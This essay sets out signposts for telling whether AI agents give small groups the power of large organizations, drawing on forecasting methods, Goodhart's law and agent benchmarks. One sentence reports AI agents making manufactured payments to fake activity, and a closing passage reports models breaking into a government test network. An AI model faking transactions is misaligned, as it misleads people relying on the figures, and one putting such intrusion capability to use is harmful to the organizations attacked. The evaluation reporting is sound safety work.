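# Signposts for tracking whether small groups are gaining the power of large organizations

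## What large-organization power is and what would show small groups gaining it

Large-organization power is the ability to produce, own, persuade or compel on a scale that used to need hundreds of people or more. Companies, parties, unions and government agencies have it because they can keep many people working toward one purpose for years. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, and some founders and investors expect a handful of people to match an organization of a thousand soon. Others expect the same systems to strengthen whoever already has the most money and computers. Both predictions concern things that statisticians, election officials and payment companies can count, so evidence can decide between them if someone works out beforehand which counts are relevant.

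### What a thousand people can do that five cannot

Large organizations differ most plainly from small groups in what they can produce and earn. A company of a thousand people can answer its phones day and night. Staffing a single line around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, so a team of five could do it but would have time for almost nothing else. The larger company also has more kinds of specialists. In his April 2025 essay *Power to the people*, the AI researcher Karpathy wrote that an organization's special strength is its ability to hire engineers, analysts, lawyers and marketers and concentrate their expertise in one entity.

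The law already lets one person own a factory or a fleet of ships, but managing the property and its transactions takes staff to vet suppliers, negotiate contracts, keep accounts, collect debts and answer lawsuits. In an interview for *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024), the venture investor James Currier pictured Ford as eight buildings for eight functions, including procurement, manufacturing and sales.

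In politics, an organization with more people can speak with more voters. If each person speaks with forty voters a day, five people reach 6,000 in a month and a thousand people reach 1.2 million. A large party or lobby can also recruit candidates in every district, read every draft bill and send someone to every hearing.

The last kind of power is the ability to compel and to disrupt. Compelling people to comply, as a tax office or a police force does, takes inspectors, records and courts. Disruption takes far fewer people. Five saboteurs could black out a town long before AI existed, so a rise in the damage small groups do is weak evidence that they could govern.

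### Small groups, agents and identity checks

A small group is one to about fifty people who decide and act together, with no larger staff behind them. The last condition excludes both the board of a large company and a founder who has no employees on paper but contracts out the work. Dan Sutera, a startup founder, told Confino that a one-person company built on contractors would deserve an asterisk in the record books.

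An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools or accounts, without a person approving each step. This loosens the limit that working hours place on a group's output. If people had to approve every step, five of them would still do roughly five people's work.

An identity check is a rule or procedure that ties an account or action to a verified person or legal entity. For example, a bank may ask for a passport before it opens an account. Without such checks, five people with agents could pass for five hundred customers, donors or constituents.

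### Where the word "signpost" comes from

A signpost is an observable event or threshold, chosen in advance, that would be evidence for one account of what is happening over another. The technical term comes from military planning and intelligence analysis.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) comes from RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government. It sets out a planning method for the US Army, developed after the Cold War had ended and extrapolation from current trends was no longer a safe guide. The planner lists the assumptions a plan depends on, picks out those that could fail within the planning period, and defines signposts for them. *Assumption-Based Planning* defines a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. The planner then identifies actions that influence whether an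 assumption fails and actions that prepare for its failure.

One of their examples comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, but they could fall steeply if European governments dropped an informal 35 percent limit on the Soviet Union's share of their oil and gas markets. Shell therefore had to watch for a thaw between the Soviet Union and NATO, which would come well before any change in gas prices.

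Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts to be both unambiguous and genuine, and they thought ambiguity was the harder problem. Suppose the assumption is that the United States will keep acting as the world's policeman. If the United Nations intervenes in a conflict instead, nobody has a reason to fake the event, but one intervention wouldn't settle whether the assumption has failed, and neither would interventions in three of the next four conflicts. Dewar and colleagues treated each case as corroborating evidence to be weighed against any countervailing cases. They also preferred signposts that an opponent would find hard to misrepresent.

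Much present-day law and policy depends on an assumption of the kind RAND had in mind, that large effects need large staffs. For instance, the US federal law on advance notice of mass layoffs applies to employers with 100 or more workers.

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* includes "Indicators or Signposts of Change" among its structured techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to counter an analyst's fixed ideas. A companion volume, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), recommends the technique to analysts who have followed one subject for so long that they may miss the significance of small changes. Anyone who reads AI news every week runs the same risk. The training firm Pherson Associates (2012) defined an indicator more strictly, as a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together without the phenomenon it indicates. Analysts can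 quantify this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a signal if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

It is not settled whether any of this improves forecasts. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that researchers still debate whether structured techniques improve analysis at all. The more modest case for signposts is that a threshold written down in advance is harder to reinterpret once the result is known.

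### Three rival hypotheses

The leveling hypothesis is that AI increases the power of small groups relative to large ones. Its best-known statement comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in an interview that Confino reported in February 2024. Altman described a betting pool among technology executives on the first year with a one-person billion-dollar company, something "unimaginable without AI". He has since told the *New York Times* that the bet appeared to be won, thanks to a telehealth seller called Medvi. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* disputes the newspaper's story. Even an undisputed one-person billion-dollar company would be only one corroborating instance in RAND's sense.

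Altman's more recent claims are more about the number of businesses than their size. Kelly (2026) reported in *We are about to see the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses* that in August 2026 Altman predicted a record wave of small firms, because AI lowers the barriers of financing and technical skill. Kanchwala (2026), in *Revenge Of The Idea Guys*, described an example of what Altman had in mind, which was software for a narrow trade, sold to about 50 customers at roughly $500 a month each. That comes to $300,000 a year, which is a good living for one person but nowhere near the power of a large organization. Altman also runs a company that sells the tools, which is a reason to look for the argument elsewhere.

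Karpathy described language models as having near-expert ability in many fields but being shallow and fallible in each. An organization already employs experts in those fields, so the models make it somewhat better at things it could already do. An individual is usually expert in one field at most, so the same models give that person access to law, programming and data analysis all at once. Large organizations also adopt new tools slowly because of old computer systems, security rules, legal risk and internal politics.

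The argument depends, as Karpathy acknowledged, on the best models being cheap and a billionaire getting the same one as everybody else. Once money could buy dramatically better AI, large organizations would use their resources to buy more of it. The condition of equal access looks weaker now, because a buyer can pay to run more agents. Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an October interview with Altman, covered how "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem, makes massive swarms of agents possible.

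The concentration hypothesis is that AI helps everyone but helps those with capital and computing power most. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, derived it from the economics of information. Anyone can copy information almost for free, so in a competitive market its price falls toward zero. Its producers were protected partly by law and partly by the difficulty of extracting something useful from a mass of documents. AI removes much of that difficulty for everyone. The profit then goes to actors who can exploit a discovery at scale, for example by manufacturing an invention while keeping the key details private. Every merger between such actors adds to their advantage. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", very few actors, or only one, hold financial and market power.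 This is a position paper in favor of collective bargaining by writers, researchers and other producers of information, and its argument is theoretical. In response to the objection that freely available models will spread the power around, Vincent and colleagues argued that this may fail if the best closed models stay ahead or if profiting from an open model still takes capital.

Other versions of the hypothesis concern who controls the models themselves. The American civil-liberties group ACLU warned that if one or a handful of entities control the language models everyone uses, they will have enormous power even if the technology improves only gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further and lists among its dangers a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This scenario makes it harder to say which groups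 count as small. Five executives who direct an AI company are not a small group today, because they rely on thousands of employees. If AI came to do those employees' work, the five executives would be a small group with extreme power. A few people could therefore come to rule without anyone outside the large organizations gaining power.

Under the parity hypothesis, small and large groups both gain power and the gap between them stays about the same. It has fewer advocates, perhaps because it is less newsworthy. In this view, large firms keep up by copying small ones. The newsletter writer Vendrell expected companies that were cutting staff in favor of AI to start treating individual employees like one-person startups inside the firm. Large firms can also buy small ones. Confino recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012, and that the dating site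 Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit in 2008 with a single employee. Plenty of Fish had about 75 employees by the time it sold to Match Group for $575 million in 2015. Both companies succeeded without modern AI, so a high price for a tiny firm doesn't prove that AI has changed anything.

Each of the three hypotheses could be true in a different area. Small groups could gain on large ones in disruption, keep pace in software, and fall behind in anything that requires factories or data centers.

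### Absolute and relative gains

A small group makes an absolute gain when it can do more than before, and a relative gain when it can do more compared with its large rivals. In an invented example, a firm of five people has value added (revenue minus spending on goods and services from others) of $1 million a year, while its rival has a thousand employees and value added of $300 million. If AI triples the small firm's value added, the firm has made an absolute gain, but whether it has also made a relative gain depends on how the rival's value added changes.

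| Case | Five-person firm | Thousand-person rival | Rival's size as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1 million | $300 million | 300 |
| Leveling | $3 million | $360 million | 120 |
| Parity | $3 million | $900 million | 300 |
| Concentration | $3 million | $1,500 million | 500 |

In all three later cases, the owners of the small firm would say that AI tripled their business, so we could not tell the hypotheses apart by interviewing them or by looking at statistics on small firms alone. The multiple is a better measure here than the dollar gap, because it shows whether the two firms are growing at different rates. Even under leveling, the dollar gap widens from $299 million to $357 million, while the multiple falls by more than half.

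Whether absolute or relative gains matter more depends on the kind of power. Elections and markets of fixed size are contests, so a campaign that doubles its reach gains no advantage if its opponent does the same. For disruption, absolute capability matters more. A team that can shut down a hospital's computers is dangerous regardless of what large agencies can do, unless the hospital's defenses have kept pace. A small group can also become able to do what once took hundreds of people while falling further behind today's large organizations.

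Adding up the revenue of many small businesses can also mislead. Ten thousand businesses like the one in Altman's example would together earn $3 billion a year, but none would have the power of a large organization.

### From capability to official response

If small groups are gaining power, the evidence should appear roughly in causal order. First, agents become capable of doing an organization's work, and people then use them for real tasks. Small groups start to earn more, hold more money and pay through their agents. Some of them use the money and the agents' labor to get political results, such as winning elections or changing laws. Finally, legislatures and agencies respond with rules on agents and identity checks.

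Early signs in this chain are weaker evidence of power than later ones, partly because any of the remaining links can fail. An agent may pass a test but attract no customers, or a business may earn millions but have no interest in politics. If each link held with a probability of 60 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a gain in capability would lead to political results about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and a gain in money 60 percent of the time. Early signs are also weaker because all three hypotheses predict them. A more capable agent is on sale to both a five-person firm and its thousand-person rival, so a record test score doesn't show which will benefit more. Money and votes are better evidence of who benefited.

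Later signs can be hard to define, as RAND's planners found. In the Army exercise that Dewar and colleagues described, signposts for new weapons were fairly clear and came with a rough timetable, because planners knew about how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a weapon in service. For political change, the workshop found no single incident that would mark the new situation, despite a concerted effort. One partial remedy in their method is the contingent signpost, which planners begin to monitor only after another has been triggered. A jump in what agents can do would then be a reason to start counting small firms' revenues, and a jump in those revenues would be a reason to examine campaigns closely.

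The stages also don't have to occur in order. Disruption can happen without the middle stages, because an attacker needs capability and a target but not revenue or voters. Officials can respond early, out of fear or at the urging of large firms that want their small competitors to face more paperwork. A strict identity check can stop the sequence near its start by denying agents access to the accounts they need to earn money.

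## What makes an indicator early and hard to fake

A sign that small groups are gaining power is useful only if it is more likely to appear when they are gaining power than when they are not. The likelihood ratio is the sign's probability in the first case divided by its probability in the second. Faking raises the second probability, which moves the ratio toward 1. At 1, the sign is not evidence either way.

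### How far one signal should move a belief

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that small groups are gaining on large organizations. The analyst judges that a signpost has an 80 percent chance of appearing if small groups are gaining and a 40 percent chance if they are not, so its likelihood ratio is 2. By Bayes' rule, seeing the signpost multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. The odds become 2 to 4, which raises the analyst's estimate to 33 percent.

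Counting gives the same answer. Small groups are gaining power in 20 of 100 imagined worlds. The signal appears in 16 of those 20 and in 32 of the other 80. An analyst who sees the signal is therefore in one of 48 worlds, and small groups are gaining power in 16 of them, or a third.

If faking raises the false-alarm rate from 40 to 70 percent, the signal appears in 56 of the 80 worlds where nothing is happening, and seeing it raises the belief to only 22 percent. It would take about five independent signals this weak to match one of the original signals. A missing signal also becomes less informative, since it should lower the belief only to 14 percent, compared with 8 percent without faking.

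A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that once we know whether small groups are gaining, seeing one signal doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. Two independent signals, each with a ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 4 and bring the belief to 50 percent. Two copies of one signal, such as two newspaper stories that retell the same press release, leave it at 33 percent. Most real pairs fall between these cases. If the second signal follows the first 90 percent of the time when small groups are gaining and 70 percent of the time when they aren't, the pair brings the belief to 39 percent.

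| What the analyst sees | Chance if small groups are gaining | Chance if not | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| One signal that people often fake | 80% | 70% | 22% |
| Two independent signals | 64% | 16% | 50% |
| Two copies of one signal | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| No signal, without faking | 20% | 60% | 8% |

Accurate signals can also have a poor ratio. The number of small firms whose revenue has tripled would be high under leveling, parity or concentration, so its ratio is close to 1 even if every firm reports truthfully.

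### Lead time

An indicator's lead time is the time between when it crosses its threshold and when the outcome it is meant to predict occurs. Economists who study the business cycle classify statistics as leading, coincident, or lagging, depending on whether they turn before, with, or after the economy.

The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes leading, coincident and lagging indexes for the United States. Its *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Edged Up in July* (2026) lists building permits, share prices and consumers' expectations among the leading components. Permits lead because a builder needs a permit before hiring a crew. The four coincident components are payroll employment, personal income apart from government transfers, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. The average length of unemployment is a lagging indicator because the long-term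 unemployed are often the last to find jobs in a recovery.

Leading indicators give more false alarms than coincident ones, because something can still intervene after the signal appears. The leading index was shrinking at about 8 percent a year through most of 2023, according to The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November* (2023), yet no recession followed that year or the next. Weak consumer expectations led the index's decline in 2025, according to the Board's *Leading Economic Index November 2025*, but the economy grew at a 4.4 percent rate in the third quarter. Builders have usually paid for plans by the time they apply for a permit, whereas consumers commit to nothing by giving an opinion in a survey.

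An indicator's usable lead time is shorter than its lead time in the data, because data take time to publish and people take time to act. If an indicator crosses its threshold twelve months before the outcome but statisticians publish it fourteen months late, the warning arrives two months after the outcome. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) worked out what officials need from early warning indicators (EWIs). They asked for at least a year's notice, partly because banks get a year to comply when regulators raise capital requirements. They set a maximum of five years because officials who act against a popular boom too early lose political support. They also wanted signals that persist, because officials watch a trend for some time before acting on it.

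Few indicators work equally well months and years before an event. In one sample of 27 economies and 25 crises, the share of income that borrowers spend on repaying debt was extremely precise in the last year before a crisis but less so earlier. The gap between credit and its long-run trend performed consistently up to five years ahead. An analyst could use the credit gap to decide when to start watching the repayment share.

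Drehmann and Juselius also showed that the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the worked example, the odds after one clean signal are 1 to 2. Acting on it, say by requiring stricter identity checks, makes sense only if the harm from acting needlessly is less than half the net benefit of acting in time.

### What currency crises teach about false alarms

In some fields, analysts can estimate likelihood ratios from past cases instead of relying on judgment. One example is currency crises, in which a currency loses much of its value or the central bank uses up its reserves defending it. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed a warning system for these crises in *Leading indicators of currency crises*. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested whether that system would have warned of the 1997 Asian crisis.

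The system tracks 15 monthly indicators. Each one signals when it crosses a threshold, such as the top 20 percent of its values for that country. Every month then falls into one of four cells.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]. The first fraction is the share of calm months with a false alarm, and the second is the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one. The ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so lower is better. For each indicator, Kaminsky and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.

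Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the noise-to-signal ratios for 23 countries between 1970 and April 1995. The best indicator was the deviation of the real exchange rate (the currency's value adjusted for prices) from its trend. Its ratio was 0.25, which is a likelihood ratio of 4, based on 70 crises. The ratio for share prices was 1.59. Their warnings were more common in calm months than before crises, so a warning was weak evidence that no crisis was coming.

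The system did much worse on crises outside the data used to build it. Between May 1995 and December 1997, a combined index put the probability of a crisis above 25 percent, the threshold for an alarm, in 31 of 122 pre-crisis months and 52 of 338 calm ones. The likelihood ratio was only about 1.7, and 63 percent of the alarms were false. Berg and Pattillo still found the forecasts better than guesswork.

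Raising the cutoff to 50 percent makes the ratio look excellent, at about 14, because five of six alarms were right, but the system missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months. Bespalova (2015), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, objected more generally that choosing thresholds by the noise-to-signal ratio limits false alarms but misses many crises. Bespalova also pointed out that the method has no fixed lead time, since a signal counts as good whether the crisis comes one month later or 23.

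Nobody can calibrate signposts for small groups in this way yet, because there is no agreed past case in which AI gave small groups the power of large organizations. Cells A and C are therefore both empty, and the second fraction is zero divided by zero. The 80 percent in the worked example has to be a judgment.

Analysts can still estimate the false-alarm rate, because the decades before modern AI provide cases for cells B and D. Facebook's purchase of Instagram belongs in cell B for any signpost based on the sale price of tiny firms. An indicator that crossed its threshold several times before language models existed is a poor one. But this estimate will go out of date if AI makes indicators easier to fake.

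Two of Berg and Pattillo's cautions also apply. With few crises and many candidate variables, researchers can easily find an indicator that fits past crises by luck. And a warning system that works may stop working after publication, because governments and creditors respond to it.

### When faking pays

Publication also tells people which number to fake. Faking pays when

reward > direct cost + (probability of detection × penalty).

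The right-hand side is the cost of faking. The condition is a simple case of the model in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), where a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The reward here is therefore the gain over the best honest alternative, and the condition assumes that the person faking neither seeks nor avoids risk.

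For instance, suppose a startup could raise an extra $500,000 by showing investors fake revenue, which it can create for $20,000 by sending money in a circle through friendly companies. If the chance of detection is 5 percent and the penalty is $2 million, the expected cost of faking is $120,000, so it is profitable. An audit that raises the chance of detection to 30 percent raises the expected cost to $620,000, which is more than the startup would gain.

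Without the audit, the authorities would need a $12 million penalty to get the same effect, and a five-person firm probably couldn't pay it. Small groups often have little to lose, so heavier fines protect an indicator less than better checks do. Becker's evidence also favors checks. Studies of seven felonies found that offenses usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment.

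### Costly signals and cheap writing

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a signal distinguishes capable people from others only if it is easier for the capable to produce. A signal that is hard to fake is therefore still useless if it is just as hard to produce honestly.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell which are which. An amount of education *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 2 − *y\** with the education and 1 without it, so they skip it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker would net 2 − *y\**/2 with it, so they get it if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches them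 nothing.

If a new tool cuts both costs to a quarter, everyone can afford to meet the old requirement, so it no longer separates the two kinds of worker. A requirement between 4 and 8 would separate them again. But if the tool makes the cost the same for both, no requirement works. An analyst can therefore raise the threshold when a signal gets cheaper for everyone, but needs another indicator when the difference in cost disappears.

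Language models seem to have made tailored job applications a less reliable sign of a good worker. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com and measured how closely each application fitted the job posting. Before language models, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, it no longer predicted this. In a simulation of the earlier market without the signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

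Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used data from the same platform in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. After the platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between how well letters were tailored and callbacks fell by 52 percent. The fall was immediate and larger among experienced employers. Employers turned to work histories, which take much longer to build. But a signal that is hard to fake may also be uninformative. Galdin and Silbert estimated that workers' observable characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

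Spence used "signal" for traits that people can alter and "index" for those they can't, such as age. A company's founding date is nearly an index, though people do buy dormant companies to look established.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what analysts chose it to track once people gain by changing it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, only one of which requires an opponent.

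In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose luck accounts for half the variance in revenue per employee. Under a simple statistical model, a firm that reports $2 million per employee above the average should then be expected to keep only about $1 million of that lead. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, treats this variant as the easiest to handle because Bayes' rule gives the correction.

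The extremal variant is harder to anticipate. A measure that works in the usual range can lose its meaning at the extremes. Revenue per employee may fairly compare two manufacturers with 200 and 2,000 workers, but for a company with one employee and forty contractors, it mostly reflects the founder's decision to hire contractors instead of employees.

Causal failures come from the authorities' own actions. A teacher who trains pupils in test-taking can raise their scores without teaching them more of the subject. A government that pays people to register one-person companies will get more companies, but none will be more powerful as a result.

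The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law includes deliberate faking. Manheim and Garrabrant retold the possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A prize for the first one-person billion-dollar company would similarly reward founders for moving their staff to someone else's payroll. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful. The objection is fair for anyone choosing indicators, because different kinds of faking need different checks, such as bank records for fake revenue and contracts for hidden staff.

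*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pushing a measure too far can be merely useless or do harm, depending on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur, with frequent large gaps favoring harm. This suggests being more suspicious of indicators that have no upper limit. A record number of payments deserves more doubt than a record low headcount, because a person with two accounts can send the same dollar back and forth a million times, while a firm with ten workers can hide at most ten.

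### Are early indicators easier to fake?

One could argue that the earlier an indicator moves, the easier it is to fake, because early acts take few resources and so are easy to imitate, and people get attention for performing them.

Early acts tend to take little time or money, but some are expensive. A founder can announce a company, register it and publish a demonstration within a week, while audited profits take years. Workers in Spence's model, however, pay for their education before anyone hires them, and a drug company pays for trials long before it sells a pill.

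An indicator that is easy to produce isn't necessarily easy to fake, because faking it depends on how hard it is for someone without the capability. Opening a safe takes seconds with the combination and hours without it. A test with unpublished questions is also much easier for people who have the capability, at least until the questions leak. Tailored job applications never took much effort, but they were informative as long as good workers found them easier to write than bad workers did.

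Early indicators are easier to fake than later ones mainly because fewer people have checked them. Attention does reward early signs, since investors and reporters want to hear about a trend before everyone else, but it also brings scrutiny, as when Techdirt went through the *New York Times* story about Medvi. Later signs often carry larger rewards. Winning an election is worth more than announcing a campaign, and an inflated profit can sell a whole company.

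Some early acts are still hard to fake, including some that carry legal liability. An application for a building permit is an official filing about a place that an inspector can visit. Someone who opens a bank account under a false name risks prosecution. But liability deters faking only to the extent that fakes are likely to be detected, so a register that nobody inspects gives little protection.

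Other early acts need an independent counterparty who loses money if the claim is false. An insurer that agrees to cover the mistakes of a five-person firm's agents has a reason to check first whether the agents work. A supplier that ships goods on credit and a customer who pays a large deposit have the same reason. A venture investor provides less reliable evidence, because the investor can still profit by selling the shares in time if the company only looks valuable. The counterparty may also be the claimant under another name, as in the manufactured payments that some AI agents make.

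### Hiding

Some groups gain by looking weaker than they are. A firm may keep its headcount or revenue below the level at which a regulation applies, and a team of attackers wants to go unnoticed. Other groups want to look like many people. Five activists who send 5,000 letters under different names hope that officials will see a popular movement, so a count of victories by small groups would miss their success. Large organizations can speak through what seem to be independent small businesses, which makes small groups look more powerful than they are.

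Hiding a signal, like faking one, is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds the direct cost plus the expected penalty, but it affects belief differently. Suppose hiding lowers the chance of seeing the signal from 80 to 50 percent when small groups really are gaining, while the false-alarm rate stays at 40 percent. Seeing the signal then raises the belief from 20 to only 24 percent. Not seeing it lowers the belief to 17 percent, compared with 8 percent if nobody hides, so a lack of evidence is not very reassuring when groups have reason to hide.

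A reported figure is more useful when we know whether people have a reason to exaggerate or understate it. Business owners tend to report too little income to the tax office and too much to investors, so the tax return gives a lower bound and the investor presentation gives an upper bound. If a one-person company reports $2 million on its tax return and $9 million in its investor presentation, the true figure is probably between them.

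Hidden activity can also leave traces in statistics that few people try to manipulate, such as the amount of cash in circulation. Becker noticed that US currency in circulation rose from 5 percent of consumer spending in 1929 to 8 percent in 1965, even though credit cards and rising incomes should have reduced the need for cash. Becker attributed the rise to more tax evasion and other illegal business, where people prefer cash because it leaves no record. This evidence is indirect, and other explanations are possible.

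### Questions to ask of any indicator

1. What does it count? Accounts, companies and people are easy to confuse, and one person can own a thousand accounts. A precise definition also says who is excluded, such as contractors.
2. Who gains if it moves, and in which direction? The reward may be money, publicity, votes or freedom from a rule. If everyone with an interest wants the number to be high, a low reading is fairly trustworthy.
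3. Who checks it? An auditor, a court or a counterparty with money at stake raises the cost of faking. A dashboard run by a company that sells the product does much less.
4. How late do its publishers release it? The delay comes out of the lead time, and a first estimate that statisticians later revise heavily may be too unstable to act on.
5. Do large organizations move it too? If a thousand-person company would raise the number as much as a five-person one, the indicator measures the spread of AI and can't show who is gaining from it. Analysts then need separate figures for small and large organizations, over the same period and by the same definition.

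## Tests of whether AI agents can do an organization's work

Controlled tests come first in the chain from capability to official response because they can show what people could do with an agent, such as run a company or break into a hospital's computers, before anyone has done it. The warning can still come after a model's launch. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before its launch. The institute published the results on December 1, about two weeks after the launch.

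### Running a shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which an agent ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* noted that it emailed employees when the shelves needed filling. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run the shop.

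A second phase went better. Anthropic gave the agent software to track customers and opened machines in New York and London, and weeks that ended in a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also made another agent chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. In a similar trial at a newspaper's office, Futurism reported, the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. All of these trials used models that their developers have since replaced several times.

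Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, to compare models under the same conditions. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after one simulated year. The research group Epoch AI notes that this version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so the leader made about a quarter of that.

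Those agents had no competitors. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three other models, first alone and then competing at the same location.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

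The models were just as capable in the second test, but each earned less because the others were selling to the same customers. The usual score therefore measures an absolute gain, and a shop owner whose competitors have equally good agents should expect a smaller one.

Andon Labs has since run a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In December 2026 the 15 businesses on display had made a total of 12 sales. Ten had sold nothing, and all 15 had lost money, from $18 to $503 each. New businesses often lose money at first, so the losses aren't very informative. The lack of customers is more informative, because a real business has to find its own customers, which the simulation supplied.

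The company has also tried agents in physical shops. Distill Intelligence, which tracks news about AI companies, reported that an agent called Mona had generated 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event in exchange for exposure. The sales figure alone doesn't show whether the shop made a profit.

### Paid and professional work

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as animations and architectural designs. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. Their judgments are a much better guide to an agent's earning power than its score on exam questions. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects, but that figure is too old to describe current agents.

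In a newer test with a similar standard, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of capabilities.

OpenAI has studied how often agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published in November, estimates that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that success also varied widely by type of task, with rates of 79 percent for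 monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These numbers are rougher than they look. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), said that an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and that OpenAI left out uncertain cases. It also said that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) pointed out.

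The figures also come from inside OpenAI, a large company with its own computers, code and experts. In October the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and some used up to $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Five people working at the median rate would pay $12,000 a day, or $3 million over 250 working days, because they would have to pay list prices, while OpenAI runs its own models. Median use had been just over $600 a day in mid-August, which fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Few small groups could keep up with that spending, so the research figures fit the concentration hypothesis at least as well as leveling.

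### Cost per task

Cost can show progress that a success rate misses. The AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, called Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two newer models have the same success rate, but the median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of 61 percent, and the median time dropped from 42.6 to 15.4 hours. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run costs less than a day's wages for a security engineer.

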